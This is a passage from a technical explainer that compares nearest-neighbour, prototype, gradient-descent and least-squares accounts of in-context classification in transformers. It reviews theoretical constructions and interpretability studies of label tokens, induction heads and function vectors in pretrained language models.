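| Example | Label | Dot product with the query, after centring | Vote for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5.5, 5.5) | A | 9.40 | −9.40 |
| (6, 6) | B | 11.59 | +11.59 |
| (6, 4) | B | 7.31 | +7.31 |
| (4, 6) | B | 7.11 | +7.11 |
| (2, 0) | A | −10.24 | +10.24 |
| (0, 2) | A | −10.44 | +10.44 |
| (0, 0) | A | −14.72 | +14.72 |

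The total is about 52, so the answer is B. More than two thirds of it comes from the three distant A examples. They lie on the opposite side of the average from the query, so their dot products are negative and their A labels count towards B. The most distant example contributes more than any other. kNN would ignore these examples, and a softmax head could give them only small positive weights, which would count towards A.

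As with the prototype rule, voting and fitting a line are two descriptions of the same sum. Von Oswald and colleagues acknowledge that one gradient step from zero is also a kernel-weighted average of the labels, but they consider that view limited because it comes from looking at a single layer. The two accounts' predictions differ only if the model takes further steps, corrects for correlations between the input columns, or uses a measure of similarity that falls off sharply with distance.

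### Further steps and correlated columns

In a stack of linear-attention layers, each layer can take one more step without storing any weights. It subtracts from every example's label the part that the step accounted for, and the next layer works on the remainder. On the centred seven-point prompt with $\eta=0.05$, the first step leaves the B example at (6, 6) with a remaining label of 0.55 instead of 1. The A example at (5.5, 5.5) is on the wrong side of the boundary, so its remaining label grows in magnitude, from −1 to −1.36. It therefore has more influence on the second step than on the first, which never happens in a simple vote.

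If the steps continue, the weights approach the least-squares fit, which has the smallest possible squared error. With a free threshold, least squares puts the boundary for the seven points at $x_1+x_2=7.66$ and still labels the query B. The boundary keeps the same slope throughout because the seven points are symmetric about the diagonal.

The slope changes when the columns are correlated. Suppose two normally distributed columns have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and the label is B whenever the first column is positive. The second column is irrelevant once we know the first, but because of the correlation, the class averages differ almost as much in the second column as in the first. The table shows how different methods would weight the columns, given plenty of examples, and how they would label the query (0.5, −1), whose correct label is B. Ridge regression, explained below,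 is least squares with a penalty $\lambda$ on large weights. Here $\lambda$ is measured per example, and the gradient steps have size 0.5.

| Method | Weight of column 2 relative to column 1 | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step, or the prototype rule | 0.90 | A |
| Ridge regression, λ = 1 | 0.76 | A |
| 10 gradient steps | 0.43 | B |
| Ridge regression, λ = 0.1 | 0.31 | B |
| 50 gradient steps | 0.04 | B |
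| Least squares | 0 | B |

kNN would also answer B if there were enough examples, since nearly all of the query's neighbours would have a positive first column. So a query like this can distinguish the prototype rule from both kNN and a fully fitted linear classifier.

The matrix formula shows where the correction comes from. With the examples' inputs as the rows of a matrix $X$ and their labels in a vector $y$, ridge regression gives

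$$w=(X^\top X+\lambda I)^{-1}X^\top y,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Setting $\lambda=0$ gives least squares. The last factor, $X^\top y$, is the sum $\sum_i y_i x_i$ again, so the one-step weights are the raw material and the inverse matrix corrects them for correlations. When $\lambda$ is very large the correction all but disappears, leaving the weights pointing in the one-step direction.

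Transformers with several linear-attention layers learned part of this correction. Von Oswald and colleagues found that they usually outperformed the same number of plain gradient steps and more closely matched a variant called GD++. Each layer of GD++ takes a gradient step and also multiplies every input by $I-\gamma XX^\top$ (with inputs as the columns of $X$ this time), which shrinks the inputs most in the directions where they vary most. In the two-column example, the inputs vary 19 times as much along one diagonal as along the other. Applying this transformation once, with $\gamma=0.3$ and $XX^\top$ averaged over the examples, cuts that ratio to 3.7, so gradient descent then needs far fewer steps.

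A forum essay, *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space*, objects that GD++ looks like a method chosen to fit the result. The five-layer comparison needed ten additional tuned parameters, so close agreement there is weaker evidence than in the single-layer case, where only the step size was tuned. Whether or not this objection holds, the output of these stacked layers is linear in the query's input, so a classifier built this way has a straight boundary however many layers it has.

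Ordinary transformers also contain feed-forward layers, small networks that process each token separately. If one of these comes before the attention layer, the gradient step fits a linear model to the transformed inputs. The boundary is then straight in the model's representation but may be curved in the original inputs. The researchers trained a transformer with this arrangement to predict points on sine waves. Its predictions closely resembled those of a small network whose output layer had taken one gradient step.

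### What transformers learn from linear problems

In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) trained a 12-layer GPT-2-style transformer from scratch on linear functions of 20 inputs. Each prompt had new random inputs and new random weights for the function. They compared the model with least squares, with averaging the labels of the nearest neighbours, and with estimating the weights by averaging $y_i x_i$, which is the one-step formula again.

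With 20 noise-free examples, least squares recovers a 20-input linear function exactly. The transformer's error was 0.02 with 20 examples and 0.0006 with 40, on a scale where always predicting zero gives an error of about 1. Predictions from nearest neighbours or a single gradient step were far worse, so on this task the model was neither looking up neighbours nor stopping after one gradient step. When Garg and colleagues moved the query slightly, the prediction changed fastest in a direction almost perfectly aligned with the true weights.

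Memory of the training problems cannot explain the result. The model saw 32 million weight vectors in training, and the best match among them would still give an error of about 0.2. A model trained on only 10,000 weight vectors performed similarly, although its best match would give an error of about 0.5.

Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?*, compared predictions rather than errors. They trained a 16-layer transformer on linear problems with eight inputs. For almost any number of examples, the scaled squared difference between its predictions and those of least squares was less than 0.01. Its predictions were much further from the average of the three nearest neighbours, whether or not nearer neighbours counted for more. With fewer than eight examples, many sets of linear weights fit the examples perfectly, and the transformer's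 predictions matched those from the smallest such weights.

When the researchers added noise to the labels in the training problems, ridge regression became the better match, and the best-matching $\lambda$ was the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the true weights. This is exactly the optimal value in Bayesian statistics. So the transformer had learned a fitting method suited to its training problems.

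The method that trained models most resembled also depended on their depth. One-layer models were closest to a single gradient step, though not very close. Models with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more to least squares. Akyürek and colleagues had already proved that a transformer's weights can be set to carry out the simpler of these methods. A fixed number of layers can take a gradient step on one example, or update a ridge solution to include one more. The ridge update corrects the inverse matrix for each new example instead of recomputing it, but it has to store a whole matrix, so the construction's token vectors grow with the square of the number of input features. Trained models used much smaller vectors.

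The same group also used a small auxiliary network, called a probe, to try to recover particular quantities from each layer's representations in the trained models. On problems with four inputs, the probe could recover $X^\top y$ from about layer 7 and the least-squares weights from about layer 12. We would expect this order from a network that first sums the examples and then corrects for correlations. However, the probe results show only that the information is present, not that the prediction depends on it.

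Gradient descent may be too slow to explain how quickly these models improve from layer to layer. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, retrained the output stage for every layer so that they could read a prediction from each. They compared these predictions with gradient descent and with iterative Newton's method, which builds up an approximation $M$ to the inverse of $S=X^\top X$:

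$$M_{k+1}=2M_k-M_kSM_k,\qquad w_k=M_kX^\top y.$$

Each iteration squares the remaining error, since $I-M_{k+1}S=(I-M_kS)^2$. If $M_0$ is $\eta I$, then $k$ iterations give the same weights as $2^k$ gradient steps of size $\eta$ on the summed error. Five iterations therefore match 32 gradient steps, and ten match 1,024.

Each middle layer of the trained transformers made about as much progress as three Newton iterations, and some layers made as much as hundreds of gradient descent steps. Strongly correlated inputs, which slow gradient descent badly, made little difference to the transformers or to Newton's method. Fu and colleagues also proved that a transformer can carry out $k$ Newton iterations with $k$ layers plus a fixed number of extra ones. They note that a variant of gradient descent in later work by Vladymyrov and colleagues is similarly fast, so the evidence for the transformers'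 rate of progress is stronger than the evidence that they use a particular algorithm.

In *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?*, Giannou, Yang and colleagues (2024) proved that transformers combining linear attention with simple feed-forward layers can approximate second-order methods for fitting logistic regression, a linear classifier. They also showed that the number of additional layers grows only logarithmically with the accuracy required.

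All the trained models in these experiments learned from linear problems, for which a linear method is best. Garg and colleagues also trained transformers on decision trees and small neural networks, and the transformers learned those functions too. So the success of least squares here doesn't show that transformers are inherently linear classifiers, just as the earlier training on 1-NN labels doesn't show that they are inherently nearest-neighbour classifiers.

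### A gradient step with softmax attention

Logistic regression uses a different measure of error from least squares, but its first step from zero weights gives the same vote. With $C$ classes and zero weights, the model gives every class a probability of $1/C$. As Dragutinović and colleagues show, one step then gives class $c$ the score

$$\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_i\left(\mathbf 1[y_i=c]-\frac1C\right)x_i\cdot x.$$

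The part containing $1/C$ is the same for every class, so it cannot affect which class scores highest. The remaining part is the sum of the query's dot products with the examples of class $c$, which one linear-attention layer can compute. Logistic regression and least squares therefore differ only from the second step onwards.

To extend this to softmax attention, imagine replacing each input by a much longer list of features, $\varphi(x_i)$, such as its squares and products. The gradient step needs only the dot products $\varphi(x_i)\cdot\varphi(x)$, and a kernel $K(x_i,x)$ supplies them without anyone having to write out the lists. The score of class $c$ becomes

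$$\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}K(x_i,x).$$

With a Gaussian kernel, this is the numerator of the softmax vote. Softmax attention also divides by the total $\sum_j K(x_j,x)$, which amounts to using a step size that depends on the query:

$$\eta(x)=\frac{c_\eta\,n}{\sum_j K(x_j,x)},$$

where $c_\eta$ is a learned constant. The step is smaller for a query surrounded by many examples and larger for an isolated one. Dragutinović and colleagues call this a context-adaptive learning rate. On their task with five hidden class vectors, trained layers closely matched the formula.

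The step size multiplies every class's score by the same positive number, so it can affect the model's confidence but not its choice of label. In the experiments, a kernel gradient step with a well-chosen bandwidth and a fixed step size was almost as accurate as the trained softmax layer, but it was less confident, so its predicted probabilities scored worse. The layer with its bandwidth fixed at 1 did much worse, even though it still had the adaptive step size. The advantage in accuracy therefore comes mostly from the learned bandwidth, and the adaptive step size improves the probabilities.

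Linear attention performs worse because a dot product declines slowly as points move apart. If a query on the unit sphere coincides with one example, another example 40 degrees away gets 77% as much weight under linear attention. With a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 0.2, it would get about 0.3% as much. When the researchers plotted predictions around a circle, linear attention performed worst on classes confined to small, dense regions. Even a query identical to an example could get the wrong label if many fairly close examples belonged to another class.

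This result weakens the contrast between gradient descent and nearest-neighbour lookup. One kernel gradient step from zero gives the same labels as the softmax vote, so the step also becomes 1-NN when the bandwidth is small enough. Knowing that a layer performs gradient descent therefore tells us little about its decision boundary unless we also know the features and the number of steps.

### The dispute over pretrained language models

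Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, made a bolder claim, that language models trained on ordinary text treat the examples as a kind of implicit fine-tuning. (Fine-tuning means continuing to train a model's weights, usually on labelled examples.) They dropped the softmax from the attention formula and separated the contribution of the examples from that of the query's own text:

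$$\text{output}\approx(W_0+\Delta W)\,q,\qquad \Delta W=\sum_i v_i k_i^\top.$$

$W_0$ is what the head would apply with no examples, and $\Delta W$ looks like a weight update, but any linear-attention head can be written this way. In the regression construction, the values are errors on a specified task, so adding them up provably reduces the squared error if the step is small enough. In a language model, the value vectors could be anything, and Dai and colleagues treat them as gradients by analogy.

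They also compared in-context learning with actual fine-tuning in two GPT-style models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, on six text classification datasets. The fine-tuning changed only the key and value matrices and used the same examples once each, in the same order. Of the queries that fine-tuning corrected, in-context learning also got 85.6% right in the smaller model and 89.4% in the larger. The two methods also changed the attention outputs in somewhat similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.19 and 0.23, compared with about zero for random changes. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones.)

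The overlap in correct answers is weak evidence that in-context learning and fine-tuning work alike. On SST2, a set of sentences labelled by sentiment, the smaller model's in-context accuracy was 92.7% over all queries and 91.8% over those that fine-tuning had corrected, so it did no better where the two methods were supposed to work alike. On MR, a set of film reviews, in-context accuracy was higher on the corrected queries (97.1%, against 89.0% over all queries), but those queries may simply be easier than average. Fine-tuning was also much less accurate than in-context learning on SST2, at 73.9% over all queries.

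*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) also found problems with the internal comparison. The measure rescaled each attention output to length 1 before computing how it had changed, which alone can make unrelated changes look alike. In one example from the paper, two random changes score 0.25, higher than either average that Dai and colleagues reported. Without the rescaling, the smaller model's average fell from 0.187 to 0.102. A more serious problem was that untrained models, which cannot learn in context, scored about as high as the trained one. A corrected comparison of attention patterns was more favourable to the original claim, with the trained model scoring higher on three of five datasets.

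Information flows differently between layers in in-context learning and fine-tuning, which is a reason to doubt that the two match. When a model reads a prompt, what happens in one layer depends only on the layers before it. Fine-tuning sends error information backwards, so the update to an early layer also depends on later ones. Deutch and colleagues designed a form of gradient descent that updates each layer without information from later layers. It raised the average similarity of attention outputs from 0.102 to 0.167, which is still low. They dispute the claim that in-context learning imitates fine-tuning of the language model itself. Their criticism does not undermine the regression results, which concern a much smaller linear model represented within the transformer's activity.

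Shen and colleagues doubt that the regression results carry over to language models. At LLaMA-7B's size, more than 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices would be zero in the construction by von Oswald and colleagues, but the real matrices are far less sparse. The construction also divides by the number of examples, with no account of how the model would obtain that number. Real models might achieve the same effect with different weights, so these points count against this construction more than against the general idea.

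Their behavioural evidence is harder to dismiss. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on up to eight examples and compared its output with that of the same model given the examples in its prompt. They tried updating all the weights and, separately, only the value matrix of a middle or late layer, where earlier work suggested an internal linear model might be. On AG News, a set of news stories sorted by topic, switching from prompting to any form of fine-tuning changed more of the model's ten most likely next tokens than reordering the examples in the prompt did.

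Fine-tuning on one example at a time also depends on order, so order sensitivity alone does not rule out the version of the equivalence that Dai and colleagues tested. But in-context learning was considerably more sensitive to order than even this kind of fine-tuning. Shen and colleagues could not test every set of weights that might contain an internal model, and they conclude that the equivalence remains an open hypothesis.

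The forum essay adds that many few-shot prompts don't require the model to fit anything. If a prompt pairs three countries with their capitals and then asks about Germany, the model has already learned the answer, and the examples only show which kind of answer to give. In a regression prompt with random weights, by contrast, the task is clear and the prompt contains all the information needed for the answer. Text classification falls between these cases, depending on how meaningful the labels are to the model.

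A later line of work replaces the approximate analogy with an exact identity. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, consider an attention layer followed by a feed-forward network whose first weight matrix is $W$. Let $a$ be the attention output for the query without the examples, and $a+\delta$ the output with them. Removing the examples and changing the matrix by

$$\Delta W=\frac{(W\delta)\,a^\top}{\|a\|^2}$$

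gives the same result, because $(W+\Delta W)\,a=Wa+W\delta$. This holds for softmax attention and for any weights, trained or not. Adding the prompt's tokens one at a time produces a sequence of such updates, which the paper describes as a form of gradient descent. It also concedes that any sequence of additive updates can be written that way. With linear attention and suitable weights, the updates reduce to the least-squares step derived above.

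The identity does not help to decide between kNN and a linear classifier, because a head that copies the nearest example's label satisfies it just as well as one that fits a line. A fitted linear classifier applies the same weights to every query, but here both $a$ and $\delta$ depend on the query, so $\Delta W$ generally differs between queries. Testing whether the updates in a real language model are nearly the same for different queries would be more informative. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the identity to more realistic transformer blocks and leaves the analysis of models trained on language to future work.

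## What happens to the examples inside pretrained models

Researchers have swapped or disabled parts of trained models to learn what they do with their examples, since an identity that holds for any weights cannot show this. They largely agree on how a model processes an example. *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* (2024) divides the process into three steps. The model encodes the text of each example, merges the encoding with the label that follows, and then finds the merged encodings most similar to the query and copies them forward. The last step resembles nearest-neighbour lookup, but it can compare only the information that the merging step has kept.

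### Label tokens as carriers

Tokens in these models attend only to themselves and to earlier tokens, so the label token is the first position where the model can combine an example's text with its label. In *Label Words are Anchors*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) tested whether this combining happens there in GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion). When they stopped label tokens from attending to the preceding text in the first five layers, the models' answers on text classification tasks changed considerably. Doing the same in the last five layers, or isolating random other words instead, had almost no effect.

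In later layers, the prompt's last token collects the information that the label tokens have gathered. Its attention to each label token in these layers predicted the model's answer well, scoring nearly 0.8 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Replacing the examples with the stored vectors of their label tokens made the model run 1.8 times as fast with little loss of performance, so those vectors must hold most of what the model uses from the examples.

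Wang, Li and colleagues liken this attention to logistic regression. If the keys of the two label tokens are $k_A$ and $k_B$, then apart from a constant factor

$$\log\frac{\text{attention to B}}{\text{attention to A}}=(k_B-k_A)\cdot q,$$

which is a linear classifier's score with weights $k_B-k_A$. But their main experiments used one example per class, and in that case the candidates can't be told apart. Each class average is simply its only example, so the prototype rule and 1-NN are the same rule, and the boundary between two points is always straight. With several examples per class, each side of the ratio becomes a sum of exponentials and the boundary can bend.

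### What a label token stores

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, give the most detailed account so far. They studied three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters (Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B) on prompts that pair short sentences with arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar". The labels marked classes such as animals versus food, or English versus Spanish. Their main method was to run two prompts that differ in only one respect, copy selected internal vectors from one run into the other, and measure how much of the difference between the two answers the copied vectors reproduced.

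Swapping the two labels throughout the prompt reversed the preferred answer. In Qwen3-4B, the value vectors at the label tokens in layers 21 to 29 accounted for 86% of this effect. When one example's sentence was replaced with a sentence of the other class and its label was left unchanged, the key vectors at the label tokens in the same layers accounted for 82% of the effect. A label token thus works like a lookup entry, with the sentence's class encoded in the key and the label in the value.

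About twenty heads in the middle layers write each key by attending from a label token back to its own sentence. About ninety heads in the upper layers, which Gao and Gao call readers, compare the keys with the query's class and copy the matching labels. The theory of attention as a vote assumed this arrangement, with inputs in the keys and labels in the values.

### Induction heads

The readers are a kind of induction head. An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever followed it. If "airport" followed "Bilbao" earlier in a text, the head makes "airport" more likely the next time "Bilbao" appears.

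*Understanding In-Context Learning in Transformers and LLMs* found heads in GPT-2 that look up the most similar earlier input, and described a softer version of the same operation. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) found that disabling induction heads in small attention-only models removed almost all in-context learning. For models that also have feed-forward layers, the paper calls its evidence only suggestive. It measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, which is quite different from accuracy on labelled examples.

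Copying of this kind is inexact and depends partly on which tokens are being copied. In *Illusion or Algorithm?*, Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025) found that Pythia models, which range from 70 million parameters into the billions, can continue patterns of random tokens that they are unlikely to have memorised, but do so less well when the tokens are rare.

A plain induction head would be no use for classification. In the seven-point prompt, the last token is the end of "Label:", which also comes before each of the seven labels. A head that matched only that token would attend to all seven labels equally and find four As and three Bs, whatever the query. Gao and Gao's readers avoid this because they match the class of the input. No single reader mattered much, but disabling twenty of them together roughly halved the odds in favour of the correct label. Disabling twenty random heads from the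 same layers made no difference.

Some of the other parts have no counterpart in either kNN or a linear classifier. One is a signal that indicates whether any label has appeared more than once. Without it, the readers attend mostly to the first token of the prompt and copy nothing useful. With one example per class, the model gave the right label only about 20% of the time, compared with 60 to 80% with two and 96% with six. 1-NN needs only one example per class to copy a label.

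The readers also give more weight to recent examples, weighting the last one about 1.6 to 2.3 times as heavily as the first. About two dozen other heads suppress whichever label came last. Disabling them quadrupled the odds in favour of the correct label on average, but left the model biased towards the most recent label. Even with these heads active, reordering the examples changed the odds by a factor of more than 2.7 on half the prompts. This suggests that the order sensitivity Shen and colleagues observed in LLaMA-7B may have come from a preference for recent examples mixed with the similarity vote.

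### How much of the sentence survives

The strongest evidence against literal nearest-neighbour lookup in this circuit is a control experiment in which Gao and Gao replaced an example's sentence with a different one of the same class and length. The odds between the two labels changed by only about 8%, whereas a replacement from the other class changed them by a factor of about 18. Under 1-NN, the choice of sentence should matter even within a class, because a new sentence may be closer to the query or further from it. In these models, almost nothing about the sentence except its class affected the answer.

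Gao and Gao describe the process as a lookup with no step resembling a gradient update. But when the key is a single number, a lookup and a linear classifier can be equivalent. Suppose the key is 1 for sentences about animals and −1 for sentences about food, and the head represents the query by a number $t$, positive for animals. An animal example then has weight $e^{t}$ and a food example $e^{-t}$. If the examples are balanced and correctly labelled, the animal label gets more total weight whenever $t$ is above zero. If $t$ is also a weighted sum of the query's features, the boundary between the labels is flat, as in a linear classifier. Pretraining sets the direction of that boundary, and the examples determine only which label goes on which side.

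In such a model, a mislabelled example would weaken the correct answer by a similar amount for every query of its class. Under 1-NN, it would cause errors only in its own neighbourhood, and under logistic regression it would tilt the boundary. The prompts in these experiments are not well suited to telling the candidates apart, because nearly every sentence clearly belongs to one class or the other, so an animal sentence's nearest neighbours would mostly be animal sentences anyway.

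The circuit also works only if the model has a usable representation of the class. The models never learned to classify words by whether they had an even number of letters, or by their third letter, however many examples they were given. Gao and Gao found no linear representation of these features at the end of the prompt. When they wrote the missing class information into the label tokens by hand, accuracy rose from 50% to 71%. So the later heads could use a key when it was supplied, but the network did not create one from the examples.

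Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, reach a similar conclusion using a different method. They describe classification with arbitrary labels as "predict-then-retrieve": the model works out a familiar property of the input, then finds an example that shares it. To test whether a model could learn an unfamiliar property, they gave Llama-3-8B words whose labels came from a random linear rule applied to the model's own word vectors. With ten classes, accuracy stayed close to the 10% expected by chance. The model did much better when the same word-label pairs were repeated and it only had to find the earlier copy.

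This result is weaker evidence against line fitting than it looks. A word vector in Llama-3-8B has 4,096 entries, so the rule had more weights per class than the prompt had examples, and a conventional linear classifier would also have performed poorly. The result does show that the model retrieved easily in a setting where it failed to fit a new rule.

### Kernel regression in GPT-J

Han and colleagues asked why ordinary pretraining would produce anything like kernel regression. They model text as the output of a process that moves between hidden states, with each task starting from a state of its own. An ideal predictor would use the examples to infer which task produced the prompt and then predict the label accordingly. They prove that, as the number of examples grows, this ideal prediction approaches kernel regression with the kernel

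$$K(x,x_i)=\phi(x)^\top\Sigma^{-1}\phi(x_i),$$

where $\phi(x)$ is a list of numbers describing how the text $x$ moves the process between states, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of those numbers over pretraining text. One part of the error shrinks as examples are added. Another part does not, and it grows with the difference between the task's text and the text seen in pretraining.

The paper presents this as kernel regression, but the kernel is linear in $\phi(x)$, so the numerator of each class's share of the vote has the form $w\cdot\phi(x)$. If the total weight is positive, the boundary between classes is therefore flat in the space of $\phi$. The sum has the form of least squares, but with the covariance of pretraining text instead of the covariance of the examples. So the theorem supports a linear classifier on learned features at least as much as it supports a local vote. Han and colleagues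 connect the theorem to softmax attention, whose weights are exponential, only by what they call a loose analogy.

Their experiments used GPT-J, with the sentiment dataset SST2 as the main case. The last token attended mainly to the end of the query, the start of the prompt and the label tokens. For each of the model's 448 attention heads, the researchers computed a vote of the examples' labels, weighting each example by the attention it received. The best head's vote matched 89.2% of the model's answers.

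That agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because the model and the head had accuracies of 89.6% and 86.4%, so independent errors would already produce 79% agreement. Their error consistency (agreement on which queries each gets right, corrected for chance) is about 0.49. A table in the same paper gives different figures for SST2: 86.4% agreement and accuracies of 80.5% and 78.9%, for an error consistency of about 0.58. Both sets of figures show a real but far from complete resemblance between the model and the head.

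The fit was looser on five other datasets, where the best head for each task matched between 63% and 84% of the model's answers. Some of this agreement will be luck, since Han and colleagues chose these heads after seeing how well they matched. A single head used for all six tasks matched between 62% and 82%. The results for MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, cannot all be right. The paper reports 63% agreement between the head's vote and the model, but if the vote was 97.4% accurate and the model 38.3%, as it also reports, they could have agreed on at most 41% of answers.

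The internal vectors fit the account better. The researchers used ridge regression to recover an example's label from value vectors near its label token. They could also use the key vectors there to recover the prediction the model would make after reading the example's text alone. Gao and Gao later established a similar division between keys and values by intervention. Attention was also higher for examples whose text led to predictions like the query's, but the correlation was "not high". Han and colleagues acknowledge that kernel regression can't explain why example order matters, or why models often perform well with random labels.

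### One vector for a whole task

Other work suggests that the model condenses its examples into a description of the task. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, trace the idea to Hendel and colleagues, who discovered task vectors, and to Todd and colleagues, who discovered function vectors at about the same time. Each is a single vector that, when added to the model's internal state, makes the model perform a task without useful examples.

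To find the heads responsible, researchers average each head's output over many prompts for the same task. They then take a prompt whose labels have been shuffled, so that its examples no longer demonstrate the task, and replace one head's output with its average. The head's function-vector score is the resulting increase in the probability of the correct answer. The function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the highest-scoring heads. When Yin and Steinhardt added this vector to shuffled prompts about a third of the way through the network, most of their models were nearly as accurate as they were with correct labels.

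Such a vector cannot contain individual examples, because it averages over prompts that contained different ones. In that respect it resembles the weights of a fitted linear classifier. But the vector doesn't show what shape the decision boundary has. If the task is to give a word's antonym, the model already learned the antonyms in pretraining, and the vector may only select that task from those the model can already do.

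Yin and Steinhardt compared the importance of function-vector heads and induction heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They disabled between 1% and 20% of the heads at a time by fixing each head's output at its average, and measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten examples per prompt. Disabling function-vector heads reduced accuracy more than disabling induction heads. At first, disabling induction heads also reduced accuracy more than disabling random ones, but the two kinds of head are related. In seven of the models, the top 2% of heads by function-vector score and the top 2% by induction score had no head in common, yet a top head of either kind typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on the other score.

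They therefore repeated the experiment, leaving the top function-vector heads intact when disabling induction heads, and vice versa. In models above 1 billion parameters, disabling induction heads now had about as little effect as disabling random heads. Disabling function-vector heads still reduced accuracy substantially, and the gap between the two kinds of head widened with model size. In the smallest model, their effects were similar. On the measure used in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, induction heads mattered more in most models, so part of the apparent conflict comes from using "in-context learning" to name two different abilities.

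The two kinds of head also seem to be linked during training. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many heads that became function-vector heads had earlier behaved like induction heads, and none changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that the simpler mechanism helps the model learn the more abstract one.

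These results don't necessarily contradict the label-lookup circuit, because the two studies tested different things. Yin and Steinhardt identified induction heads by how strongly they attend to the continuation of repeated random tokens. A reader that matches the class of a sentence may not score highly on that test. In Llama-3.2-3B, Gao and Gao found that the heads with the highest induction scores restrained the readers, and disabling sixteen of them improved the model's margin. The tasks also differ. In sentence classification, the correct label is always in the prompt to copy, but the antonym of a new word usually isn't. A model could plausibly use a compressed task description for antonyms and label lookup for classification, or both together.

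### Six learners compared with eight models

In *Large language models reorganize representational geometry during in-context learning* (2026), Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues compared the candidate classifiers directly, using the models' internal representations. They tested eight instruction-tuned Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Their main dataset consisted of short sentences about moral and immoral conduct.

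The researchers labelled sentences using the models' own activations. They ran each sentence through a model, averaged its vectors at a chosen layer, and picked a direction in that space. Sentences on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to the direction had label 1, and the rest had label 0. One direction was the one that best separated moral from immoral sentences. The others were principal components, the directions along which the sentence vectors vary, ranked from most variation to least. Most components have no obvious meaning, so the model could not rely on the usual sense of a label. In the prompt, the researchers told the model that it was in a neurofeedback experiment and had to predict its own activation score.

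Each prompt contained 500 labelled sentences, and the researchers measured the model's preference between 0 and 1 just before each label. They used 100 sequences for every combination of layer and direction, and repeated each with the labels swapped. The models learned best when the labels followed the moral direction or one of the leading components. Labels based on the 512th component, along which sentences hardly differ, were much harder to learn. This helps explain why Llama-3-8B failed on a random linear rule. A rule can be perfectly linear in the model's space and still be hard to learn from examples if it depends on directions that the model barely uses.

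With more examples, the final-layer vectors of the two classes also became easier to separate, except when the labels followed minor components. Xiong and colleagues measured this with capacity, which is higher when a flat boundary can separate the classes easily, and dimension, which is roughly the number of directions in which each class spreads out. Accuracy had a correlation of 0.83 with capacity and −0.87 with dimension. Across five datasets with a single Qwen model, the correlations weakened to 0.52 and −0.58. That calculation pooled prompts of every length. Accuracy and separability both tend to rise with more examples, so some of the correlation may reflect prompt length.

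The researchers then gave six simple learners the same sequence of final-layer vectors and labels. Before seeing each new label, every learner predicted it from the earlier examples.

| Learner | What it keeps | How it scores a class |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | The average of each class | By distance to the class average |
| Exemplar | Every example | By a sum of weights that fall with distance |
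| 1-NN | Every example | By distance to the closest member |
| Bayesian class-mean | An estimate of each average and its uncertainty | By distance to the estimate, adjusted for uncertainty and class frequency |
| Online gradient descent | The weights of a linear classifier | By the weighted sum, after one update per example |
| Kalman filter | Linear weights and a matrix of uncertainties | By the weighted sum, after updates that correct for correlations |

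With the settings used here, the Kalman filter is ridge regression updated one example at a time. The researchers chose a single scaling factor for each learner to bring its confidence as close as possible to the model's, then compared the learner's predictions with the model's.

The prototype learner described the models' answers best. Xiong and colleagues present the fits only in a chart with a scale from 0.5 to 0.7, so the differences between learners are modest. The linear learners reached higher accuracy than the language models from the same vectors, so the vectors contained information about the labels that the models did not use. A model that ran ridge regression on its final layer should have used more of that information and resembled the Kalman filter more than the prototype learner.

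The result is evidence against a boundary fully corrected for correlations and against a decision that depends on the single closest example. It is not evidence against linear classification in general, because with two classes the prototype rule is itself a linear classifier. Both findings come from tasks with flat boundaries, and Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that tasks with curved boundaries might favour another learner.

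The exemplar learner was also a limited test of local voting. Its bandwidth was fixed at the equivalent of 0.71 for vectors of length 1, so an example identical to the query had a weight of 1 and one at right angles to it still had a weight of 0.14. If most of the 250 or so examples in a class are nearly at right angles to the query, their combined weight is about 34, so one perfect match hardly affects the result. The comparison therefore included a very wide vote and a vote by one neighbour, but nothing in between, such as kNN with five or ten neighbours.

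### What the final layer can conceal

All six learners worked on vectors that the model had already changed. By the last layer, a sentence's vector reflects the earlier examples as well as its own words. If earlier layers have used those examples to move the query's vector towards one of the classes, a very simple rule applied to the last layer will reproduce the answer, whatever method the earlier layers used.

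The seven-point prompt shows how this could mislead. Suppose that early layers carry out 1-NN and add the result to the query as a third coordinate, −10 for A and 10 for B. Each example's third coordinate matches its own label. The query (5.6, 5.5) is closest to an A example, so it becomes (5.6, 5.5, −10). It is now 5.2 from the average of class A and 20 from the average of class B, so the prototype rule gives A, whereas it gave B on the original coordinates. For any query in the region of the seven points, the prototype rule on the new coordinates gives the same answer as 1-NN on the old ones. A researcher who saw only the new coordinates would conclude that the network compares class averages.

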